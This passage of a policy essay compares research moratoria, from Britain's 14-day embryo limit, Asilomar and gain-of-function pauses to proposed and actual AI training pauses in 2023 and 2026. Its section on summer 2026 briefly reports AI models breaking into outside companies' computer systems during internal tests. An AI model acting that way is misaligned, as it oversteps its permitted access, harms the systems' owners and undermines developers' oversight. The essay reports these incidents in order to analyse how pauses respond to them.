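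The review delayed the gene editing for some months but seems to have constrained it little otherwise. The licence condition repeated a step that, as Penningtons noted, any British embryo project must complete before it starts. The 14-day limit had no effect because Niakan planned to stop after a week.

Other applicants have waited longer. In November 2006, teams at King's College London and Newcastle University applied to put human nuclei into cow eggs to derive stem cells, because human eggs were scarce. The HFEA postponed its decision while it worked out whether it had jurisdiction over such embryos and consulted the public. It did not license the two projects until January 2008.

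### Why 14?

The Warnock committee based its limit on the primitive streak, which usually appears on about the fifteenth day. Until roughly then, an embryo can still split into twins, and some people conclude from this that no particular individual yet exists whom research could wrong. The embryo also has no nervous system at that stage. These reasons supported a limit of around two weeks, but not one exact day. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had proposed 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form.

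Warnock openly acknowledged that convenience played a part in the choice of 14 days. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her denying that the committee had drawn the number "out of a hat", but also explaining that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records."

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on ethical questions in biology and medicine, points out that the limit is strictly a "primitive streak rule". But the 1990 Act also sets a latest day by which the streak is taken to have appeared, which makes the limit easy to enforce. An inspector who isn't an embryologist can count the days from fertilisation to the end of the experiment, subtract any time in storage, and check whether the total is more than 14.

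If Parliament had instead banned research on any embryo capable of feeling pain, inspectors would have needed an expert opinion in each difficult case, and many of the people qualified to give one would have been embryo researchers. Drafters of AI licensing bills have looked for something similarly countable, usually the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model.

A count depends on honest records. A scientist could keep an embryo out of the log or record a false date, and a visiting inspector might never know. The long prison sentence presumably discourages this, as does the usual presence of colleagues in the laboratory.

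### Two teams that stopped

An embryo normally implants in the womb at about seven days, and the limit had little practical effect while scientists had no good way to keep one developing much beyond that point in a dish. In 2016 two teams, led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz at the University of Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou at Rockefeller University in New York, published a way to do it. They let the embryos attach to the bottom of a dish in a culture medium that Zernicka-Goetz's group had first developed for mouse embryos. The embryos continued to organise themselves without maternal tissue, which surprised many embryologists. Both teams ended their experiments at around day 13.

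The Cambridge scientists would have risked prison by continuing, but no comparable statute bound the scientists in New York. Private funds paid for the New York work because Congress had barred federal money for such research. However, the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main professional body, then prohibited growing human embryos past 14 days, and a scientist who ignored them would have had trouble with her university and with journals.

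The New York team's decision to stop is strong but not conclusive evidence that the limit constrained research. Nobody knows how much longer those embryos would have survived, and the teams already had enough for two prominent papers. Later work makes it more likely that the limit prevented some research. Chinese laboratories grew monkey embryos to day 20 in 2019 and to day 25 in 2023. Nobody has published comparable results for human embryos, although scientists have plenty of reasons to want them.

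The remaining gap in knowledge is also a sign that the limit constrains research. According to Bristows' *Human embryo research*, an analysis by a London law firm, tissue from abortions lets scientists study development only after about day 28, so the two weeks before that are a "black box". Bristows' *Could research on 16-19 day human embryo provide insight* describes a study in England of a rare earlier specimen, an embryo between 16 and 19 days old. The study was lawful because the embryo was no longer alive and so came under the Human Tissue Act 2004, which has no 14-day limit. Scientists can learn a lot from a dead embryo, but they can't watch it develop.

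The threat of prison may matter less than it seems to, since a team not subject to British law stopped at about the same day as the team that was. Both teams followed the 14-day limit. Britain was the first country to write that limit into a comprehensive law, and many others adopted it.

### Pressure to move the limit

Once scientists could grow embryos to day 14, they began asking to go further. The European Institute of Bioethics' *The International Society for Stem Cell Research Drops the 14-day Limit* reports that in 2021 the society took growing embryos past 14 days off its list of prohibited research. The society still called for public discussion and wanted specialist committees to review any proposal in countries where the law allowed such work. But the change removed the clearest outside limit on how long privately funded American laboratories could grow embryos.

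In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended extending the limit on embryo research from 14 days to 28. Dutch legislators, too, had set a limit that no laboratory could reach at the time. PET's *Health Council of the Netherlands recommends doubling the 14-day limit*, a report from a British charity concerned with fertility and genetics, notes that when the Dutch law passed in 2002, laboratories could not keep human embryos alive for more than seven days.

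The HFEA followed in November 2024, also favouring 28 days, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, said in its statement that the change would help keep Britain a country where scientific innovation "can flourish", and that the embryo's special status would remain a guiding principle.

A regulator that talks like this may no longer be independent of the people it regulates. The 1990 Act partly guards against this. Doctors, people who work with embryos and people who fund such work must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the authority's ordinary members, and none of them may be its chair or deputy chair. Capture is still possible, since lay members may defer to the experts. But the HFEA was giving advice that Parliament, which makes the decision, had no obligation to take.

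The most thorough case for change came from the Nuffield Council, whose four-phase review covered the science, the ethics, public views and the policy options. Wellcome, a foundation that also funds research on early human development, paid for the review. In December 2026 the council recommended a limit of 30 days, which would include the period when the neural tube closes. The neural tube becomes the brain and spinal cord, and in spina bifida it fails to close properly.

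Only Parliament can raise the limit, and it has been slow to revisit the Act. A PoliticsHome article published after the Nuffield review began pointed out that ministers had never formally responded to reforms the HFEA proposed in 2023 and that Parliament had updated the Act only once. HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* says that the legislation has not kept pace with science. So, ten years after scientists first came close to the limit, it is still the same as it was in 1990.

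### Embryo models

Some scientists now study early development using models instead of embryos. Under the right conditions, human stem cells assemble themselves into a structure that resembles an early embryo, without egg or sperm. In 2023 a team led by Jacob Hanna at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described models with many of the features of an embryo at around day 14. British scientists who make such models do not need an HFEA licence, because the law does not generally treat them as embryos.

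The Act's definitions have caused trouble before. The 1990 version banned cloning by replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell. The scientists who produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 put a nucleus into an egg instead, so the ban did not cover their method. The Act also defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Bruno Quintavalle of the Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, argued in court that a cloned embryo fell outside this definition because no fertilisation had taken place. The High Court agreed with him in November 2001. Parliament quickly banned placing cloned embryos in a woman, and higher courts later restored the HFEA's authority over them.

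In 2008 Parliament tried to prevent a repeat. The amended Act treats an egg undergoing any process "capable of resulting in an embryo" as an embryo, and it lets ministers widen the definition by regulation as science develops. Neither change settles how to treat embryo models made from stem cells. Whether a very good model is an embryo may depend on whether it could become a baby. The only decisive test would be to put one in a womb, which almost everyone agrees nobody should do.

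The 14-day count does not fit embryo models either. Under the original Act, the count started on the day egg and sperm were mixed, and a model has no such day. It may begin at a stage that a normal embryo takes a week to reach, and then develop at a different speed, so a five-day-old model could be more advanced than a ten-day-old embryo.

For now British scientists have gone back to voluntary rules. In 2024 PET and the University of Cambridge published a code of practice under which scientists justify a separate time limit for each project to an oversight committee. This lets the limit reflect the biology, but outsiders can no longer check compliance by counting days. That November the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2024) called for legislation to distinguish models from embryos and to enforce some "red lines", including a ban on transferring a model into a person or an animal. Moris (2026),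 in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*, proposes an ethical framework for the research.

Better embryo models could also reduce what scientists may do with real embryos. A licence requires that embryos be necessary for the research, and they aren't necessary if a model can answer the question. Scientists still need embryos to check whether a model behaves like a real one.

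### Does a limit that moves still count?

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, takes the Nuffield recommendation as evidence that the limit may never have been a moral constraint, only a sign to the public that some things were forbidden. She observes that it restricted scientists little or not at all when Parliament adopted it, and that they began asking for a longer one as soon as it looked likely to get in their way. She also objects that the public hears about the benefits of extending it from the scientists who stand to gain most, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated.

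The people quoted alongside her in support of the recommendation work in the field. Norah Fogarty of King's College London, who worked on Niakan's gene-editing experiment, argues that the limit is an ethical question for society and that the public supports research into miscarriage and congenital conditions. She says scientists can't do this research properly without studying the stages at which things go wrong. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Crick welcomes the extension on condition that the work gets robust oversight, and trusts the HFEA to provide it. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to want evidence of the benefits from someone else, though it doesn't make them wrong.

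Smajdor is right about the years before 2016. Since then, scientists have been able to approach the limit and have had strong reasons to go past it, but it has not changed. If it had been only for show, it should have been relaxed by now.

The reasons for the new limit are more troubling than the change itself. Twinning can't justify a limit of about a month. MercatorNet's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule for embryo experimentation*, an opinion piece by an opponent of embryo research, notes that even on the most generous estimate an embryo loses the ability to split by about day 21. The case for 28 days rests largely on when aborted tissue becomes available, and the case for 30 on which diseases scientists could study. Both depend on what researchers need, whereas the 14-day limit was tied to a change in the embryo, the appearance of the primitive streak. By day 30 the embryo also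 has a beating heart, which many people will find hard to dismiss even though the embryo almost certainly can't feel anything.

Supporters of a later limit can reply that the primitive streak was never the only defensible place to stop. Lancaster University's *Double time limit for embryo research* summarises the argument of the ethicists John Appleby and Annelien Bredenoord, who find no "compelling moral arguments" against doubling the limit in countries that already allow embryo research. On a gradual view of moral status, an embryo matters more as it develops, and a later limit is acceptable if the research is valuable enough. This view is coherent, but it provides no natural place to stop, so any sufficiently valuable experiment could justify the next extension.

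Warnock's limit was a compromise between people who disagreed about what an embryo is, and it seems reasonable for their successors to renegotiate it in the open. The British procedure allows this, because the proposals are public, opponents can answer them, and Parliament has to vote. It is also slow enough to restrain researchers while the debate continues. But if Parliament raises the limit every time laboratories catch up with it, the rule will only delay research. Laboratories have caught up with it once so far, and the delay has lasted ten years. Nobody has reported growing a human embryo anywhere near day 30, so a new limit there would not restrict anyone at first, just as the old one did not.

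## Moratoria: when scientists or governments stopped work

A moratorium halts a defined kind of work until a stated date or until some condition is met, whereas Britain's 14-day limit has no expiry date. Scientists can agree on a moratorium in weeks, without waiting years for a statute, so people often propose one when a technique is new and nobody knows how dangerous it is. Whether it constrains anyone depends on which work it covers, whom it binds, what ends it and who checks compliance.

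### The Berg letter

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. She described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack did not want such genes in "a bug that grows in your gut", in case the virus caused cancer in people too. Berg consulted other colleagues and dropped the experiment.

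By 1973, caution in one laboratory was no longer enough. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy animal DNA inside bacteria (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Boyer's methods made it far easier to join DNA from any two organisms (Grace, 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). Biologists who heard about these methods at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy set up a committee under Berg.

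The committee replied on 26 July 1974 with a one-page letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). Its members asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already carry. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked colleagues to think carefully before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop, and most of molecular biology could carry on.

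The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on potential risks and had few data. The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. In the meantime, the committee asked the director of NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee, which became the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), and called for an international meeting early the next year.

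The letter calling for the moratorium had no legal force, and nobody inspected laboratories. Even so, *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) says the moratorium was "universally observed". The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* agrees, although many scientists protested. Berg and Maxine Singer helped to organise the process they were praising, and without inspections we know only that no breach came to light.

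However, a breach would have been hard to hide. The people who had invented the methods had signed the letter. Fredrickson, who ran NIH from 1975, recalls that most molecular biologists worked in the United States, where NIH was a major funder, and that the Medical Research Council largely funded the half-dozen leading British laboratories. Anyone who broke the pause would have wanted to publish the result, and the people who judged their next grant application would have been among the readers.

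The pause applied only to experiments, not to commerce. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, while the pause was in force. Yi notes that the university defended the patent partly as a way to control how people used the technology, though the commercial race that followed provides little evidence that the patent gave it that control.

### How the pause ended

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, but could not resolve how dangerous the experiments were. *Trust in Science*, a later paper on gene editing, explains that nobody could study the hazards of recombinant microbes without making and handling some.

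Participants at the meeting agreed instead to match precautions to a rough estimate of the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precautions. At the lowest, workers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked in a sealed laboratory with air locks and treated exhaust, and showered before leaving. Copying DNA from monkeys or apes in bacteria required the second-highest level and the use of bacteria that could barely grow outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

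The scientists ended the pause after seven months without having evaluated the hazards. They relied on the 1974 letter's other condition, adequate containment, although this depended partly on weakened bacteria that were not ready. Grace reports that the bacteria later proved hardier than their designers had believed. James Watson, who had signed the letter and then changed his mind, voted against the conference statement, as did Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg. NIH later required its grantees to take similar precautions.

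The danger seems to have been very small. By 1995 scientists had done millions of these experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health. Some people had objected to the burden of caution from the start. Yi's article quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier meeting at Asilomar in 1973 that safety precautions would slow cancer research and that "it behooves us to accept some risk." But delaying a small part of the field for seven months was a small sacrifice to guard against a hazard that nobody then understood.

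Grace is unsure whether the scientists would have kept the pause going if the experiments had looked more dangerous. They did keep a few experiments on hold, but a complete halt would have been a far larger sacrifice, and many of them wanted to get back to work and avoid government regulation. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will make a small sacrifice for a short time, but much weaker evidence about whether they would make a large one.

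### Sixty days that became a year

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In late 2011 the public learned that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use as stand-ins for people. American biosecurity advisers asked both teams to leave details out of their papers, and a public dispute followed.

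On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. They would not make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or experiment further with the strains that already spread between ferrets. The pause bound only the signatories, but these included the leaders of the main laboratories doing this work. The researchers wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and international organisations discuss it.

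Governments had not settled the conditions for the work within sixty days, so the researchers kept the pause going for a year. In January 2013 they declared it over, but only for countries that had decided on their rules. The United States had not, so its scientists had to wait, and so did foreign laboratories doing US-funded work. The US health department published its funding criteria the following month.

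Nobody policed this pause either, and no violations are known. It delayed follow-up work by a year, but the teams had already done the two experiments that caused the alarm, and both papers appeared in full during 2012.

### The American funding pause

The next halt came from the US government. In the summer of 2014, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but both made assurances about laboratory safety harder to believe.

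On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It asked scientists with existing federal grants or other funding to stop such work voluntarily. The pause was to last while expert bodies assessed the risks and the government wrote a new policy. Officials at the funding agency decided which projects the pause covered.

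NIH said that the pause had halted 21 projects. It later exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Scientists studying MERS had complained loudly, because the virus was killing people and they needed to adapt it to mice before they could test drugs and vaccines. The other 11 projects stayed stopped. The pause was a real constraint because it halted funded projects with staff and plans, and it lasted more than three years, until the health department adopted a new review framework in December 2017.

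It was not always clear which work the pause covered. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether it applied to a grant held by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit whose partners at the Wuhan Institute of Virology were building hybrids of bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth replied that the parent virus had never been shown to infect people. NIH let the work continue, provided that the scientists stopped and told the agency if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent. In this borderline case, NIH therefore relied partly on the applicant's own argument to decide whether the pause applied, and on the applicant to report if that decision proved wrong.

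### Heritable genome editing

If scientists edit an embryo's genes and then use it to start a pregnancy, the child can pass the changes on to its own children. In 2012 a technique called CRISPR made editing cheap, and in 2015 a Chinese team reported using it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December an international summit in Washington discussed how to respond. David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, chaired the organising committee.

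Its statement supported laboratory research but called it irresponsible to proceed to pregnancies until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. The organisers did not call this a moratorium, though many people treated it as one. They named nobody to judge whether either condition had been met, or to find out whether anyone was ignoring the conditions.

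He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, ignored them. In November 2018 he revealed that he had edited embryos to disable *CCR5*, a gene that most strains of HIV need to infect cells, and that twin girls had been born. A third child followed in 2019. The twins faced no unusual risk of catching HIV to justify the experiment, since doctors can already prevent a father from passing on the virus during fertility treatment. Chinese investigators said He had raised his own money, avoided supervision and forged an ethics approval. A court sentenced him to three years in prison at the end of 2019.

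He Jiankui had told several American researchers what he was planning, or that a pregnancy was under way. Some tried to talk him out of it, but none went public. Their silence gives reason to doubt that colleagues will police a voluntary pause, because they may object in private and still feel bound to keep a confidence.

In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. It would last perhaps five years, and governments would adopt it voluntarily. No such agreement followed. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represent gene-therapy scientists and companies, called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members treat patients by editing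 cells that do not pass changes on to children. A scandal over edited babies could damage that business, so their interest here seems to match the public's.

By late 2025 several start-ups were openly pursuing embryo editing. Preventive, in San Francisco, had raised about $30 million for research and said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless it could show the method was safe. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, aimed to prevent inherited disease. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration cannot consider any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, because of a clause Congress first put into a spending law in 2015. A company could look for a country without such a rule, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered the United Arab Emirates.

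The 2015 statement was supposed to prevent the first birth of an edited child, and it didn't, but it may not have failed entirely. In the seven years after He's announcement, nobody else reported such a birth, although many fertility clinics could probably have found the skills. Concern for reputation, the law and He's prison sentence must all have played some part.

### Mirror bacteria

A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants.

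The signatories recommended that nobody create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support any attempt. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these may make long-lasting drugs. Several signatories had been working towards mirror cells themselves, and one, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had abandoned her project. In 2025 the bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, called for a global moratorium, and the 2026 American gain-of-function policy bars federal money for mirror organisms.

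The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so the call has required little sacrifice from the field. Adamala still gave up work she had wanted to do, which is evidence of constraint. Disagreements over the intermediate steps will be harder to settle. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to build proteins, would help chemists make drugs but would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell.

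### What the lasting pauses had in common

| Halt | Whom it bound | What was meant to end it | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Volunteers | Better evidence or adequate containment | Nobody | No known breach in seven months |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | The signatories | 60 days of discussion | Nobody | No known breach in a year |
| Influenza, SARS and MERS, 2014 | Applicants for new federal funding | A new federal policy | The funding agency | 21 projects halted, 10 of them later exempted |
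| Heritable editing, 2015 | Nobody | Proof of safety and broad consensus | Nobody | Three births |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Volunteers, then US grantees | Compelling evidence of safety | Funders, where they have rules | No laboratory can yet make one |

The first three halts held, under similar conditions. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and many of them depended on the same funders. The list of forbidden experiments was short enough that a scientist could tell whether hers was on it. There was also a next step, such as a meeting or a new policy, so people who stopped could expect to start again.

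The 2015 statement on heritable editing also had a clear scope and a next step, because the organisers planned further summits. He Jiankui announced his results at the next one. The other two features, a small number of laboratories and their dependence on a shared funder, were missing. CRISPR is cheap, thousands of laboratories can use it, and He did not need a grant from anyone who had signed the statement. This suggests that these two features matter more than careful drafting, though five cases are too few to be sure.

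Scientists kept to the two voluntary pauses partly because they had to give up little. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished their most important experiments, and molecular biologists in 1974 had plenty of other work to do. The 2014 pause required scientists to give up more, and the government soon exempted almost half of the projects.

### Six months, and nobody stopped

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Elon Musk, who founded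 an AI company that same month.

No leading developer announced that it was joining the pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not then training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter, so it isn't evidence that the letter constrained OpenAI. The letter had a reasonably clear scope, and only a few companies could have broken the pause. But those companies had no common funder who wanted them to stop, and most of the signatories had no training runs to give up, whereas the people who asked for the 1974 pause would have done the experiments themselves.

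Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives another explanation for why the proposed pause didn't happen. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. It says models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. Whether the time could be used well is a fair test for any moratorium. Berg's committee could have passed it, since it wanted time to design containment and hold a meeting. The 2023 letter proposed that companies and outside experts spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which was a plausible but much vaguer plan.

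### The pauses of summer 2026

AI companies did stop some work three years later, after accidents. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced better evidence that the models behaved as intended.

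Anthropic's models had also entered real computer systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused training on its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks) for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, with a new monitor in place. Earlier that year, before the incidents, the company had frozen all changes to its main training environments for about a month, and staff found problems in more than a tenth of those environments. This is some evidence that developers can use a pause productively.

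These halts were real constraints, since the companies stopped or delayed planned work. But each company decided privately what to stop and when it had done enough to resume, and told the public later. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

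Many people inside the companies wanted something similar. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter came from inside the companies doing the work, and in that respect it resembled the Berg letter far more than the 2023 letter did. But the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, and did not agree to put off any particular work.

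### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. No accident had prompted the delay. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend).

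The delay applies only to Anthropic and covers one stage of work on one model. It ends when Anthropic decides that its own higher standard has been met, but not before January. It is less clear who checks that decision. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, but Amodei's September essay, which set out the plan, describes their job as checking safety practices and commitments in general.

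A reader using the name Archimedes asked under StanislavKrym's post whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would expose a sham. That may be right, although the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's plans kept quiet. Without seeing Anthropic's earlier schedule, outsiders cannot tell how much of the six-week delay is a real constraint.

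Even if all of it is, the effect may be small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The main reason for the small effect is presumably that Anthropic can keep testing ideas and improving its methods, then use them when pretraining begins. Most of the work that makes models more capable continues while a training run is delayed, whereas postponing a recombinant DNA experiment postponed its hazard for just as long.

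Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over its rivals while the date when somebody builds a dangerous system hardly changes. The delay could also be worthwhile if the company's security improves a lot between November and January, a benefit that a forecast of timing does not measure.

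Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. This could matter more than the six-week delay because it would apply to every new generation. Lifland's group estimates that if the practice continued as progress sped up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by 37 days. Gould and Bostock used the forecasting model from Lifland's group, so their estimate is not independent confirmation. They explain that the delay would be small because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only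 slightly worse.

Amodei also wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about four months. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and none of these measures would gain nearly that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing slightly while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

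### Could the whole field stop?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, does not want to lose its benefits, and believes people can build it safely. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

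The two sides disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely. If a year or two is enough, American companies might manage by slowing down together, though Amodei puts their lead over China at only 6 to 12 months in most cases. Lifland's group thinks many years are needed, and no American lead is that long. The biomedical pauses cannot settle this, because the longest lasted about three years and stopped 11 projects, and the scientists who stopped did not have shareholders or a foreign rival to worry about.

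Past moratoria suggest where an AI pause would be weakest. It helps that few companies can train a frontier model, but those companies have no equivalent of NIH, a funder that most of them need and that could make compliance a condition of its support. Most of their investors would lose money from a long halt. Berg's committee needed no government permission to coordinate, but Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between AI companies are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

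In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, including credible proof that the leading companies had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the company meant it and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead." The November delay is some evidence against him, though it was only six weeks. A stronger test would be for Anthropic to publish the standard its next model has to meet and let the outside evaluators report in January whether the model has met it.

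## Conditions on public money, and the work they do not reach

The experiments halted by the 2014 funding pause were still legal. The government had only stopped paying for them, which was enough to stop most university scientists. Most American oversight of biological research relies on the same threat of losing federal funding. Apart from a law on especially dangerous pathogens such as smallpox, which binds everyone whether or not they take federal money, Congress has never told a federal agency to regulate this research. *The Republic of Science Grants*, Bloomfield's 2025 draft article on science law, describes how NIH took on the job without being asked, using a budget of about $48 billion, more than 80% of which goes out in grants.

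### How a grant becomes a rule

If one laboratory at a university breaks NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA, NIH can suspend that laboratory's grant. It can also cut off funding for other projects at the university, or require that each of them get its approval in advance. A professor with a private donor may not worry about losing NIH money, but her dean does, because her colleagues depend on it. Johns Hopkins University received more than $800 million from NIH in 2023. Universities therefore have a strong reason to make everyone on campus follow the guidelines, so NIH doesn't have to inspect them itself.

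NIH (2026) proposes to make the bargain more explicit. Under its draft biosafety policy, a senior official at each institution would sign an assurance of compliance, which would need NIH approval and last four years.

A company that takes no grants has no NIH funding to lose. It must still obey ordinary workplace safety rules and the law on dangerous pathogens, and it needs the FDA's permission to test a drug on people. Within those limits, it can carry out an experiment that would cost a university its funding.

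The threat is credible. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*, NIH ended more than 2,500 grants, worth at least $3.2 billion, between March and June 2025, although judges have reversed some of the cuts. Most of those cuts had nothing to do with laboratory safety, which may be a problem for the safety rules. Bloomfield argues that scientists long accepted NIH's conditions because other scientists wrote them and left most of the enforcement to universities. He thinks NIH can legitimately decide how funded research is done, but not how a university disciplines its students or invests its money. Using grants for political retaliation could weaken NIH's authority, which depends heavily on its reputation.

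In November, the American Institute of Biological Sciences and 70 other scientific organisations asked Congress to block a proposed White House rule on federal grants. They too fear that the rule would expose NIH's decisions to political interference (AIBS, 2026).

### Two breaches and what they cost

In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to copy the rat insulin gene in bacteria. They carried the gene on a new vector, a small ring of DNA called pBR322. NIH's advisory committee had approved the vector, but the NIH director had not yet certified it, and the guidelines required both. When the team realised this, they destroyed their bacteria and repeated the work with a certified vector. They announced their success in May.

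Nobody at the university formally reported the breach to NIH. The journal *Science* revealed it in September, and a Senate subcommittee questioned the scientists in November. NIH withdrew none of their funding. By then it had certified pBR322, which became one of the most widely used vectors in biology, so the danger had probably been nil. The rule still delayed the team by some weeks in a race it cared about very much, and its members repeated the work. But the episode showed that a leading laboratory could break the guidelines without NIH finding out for itself.

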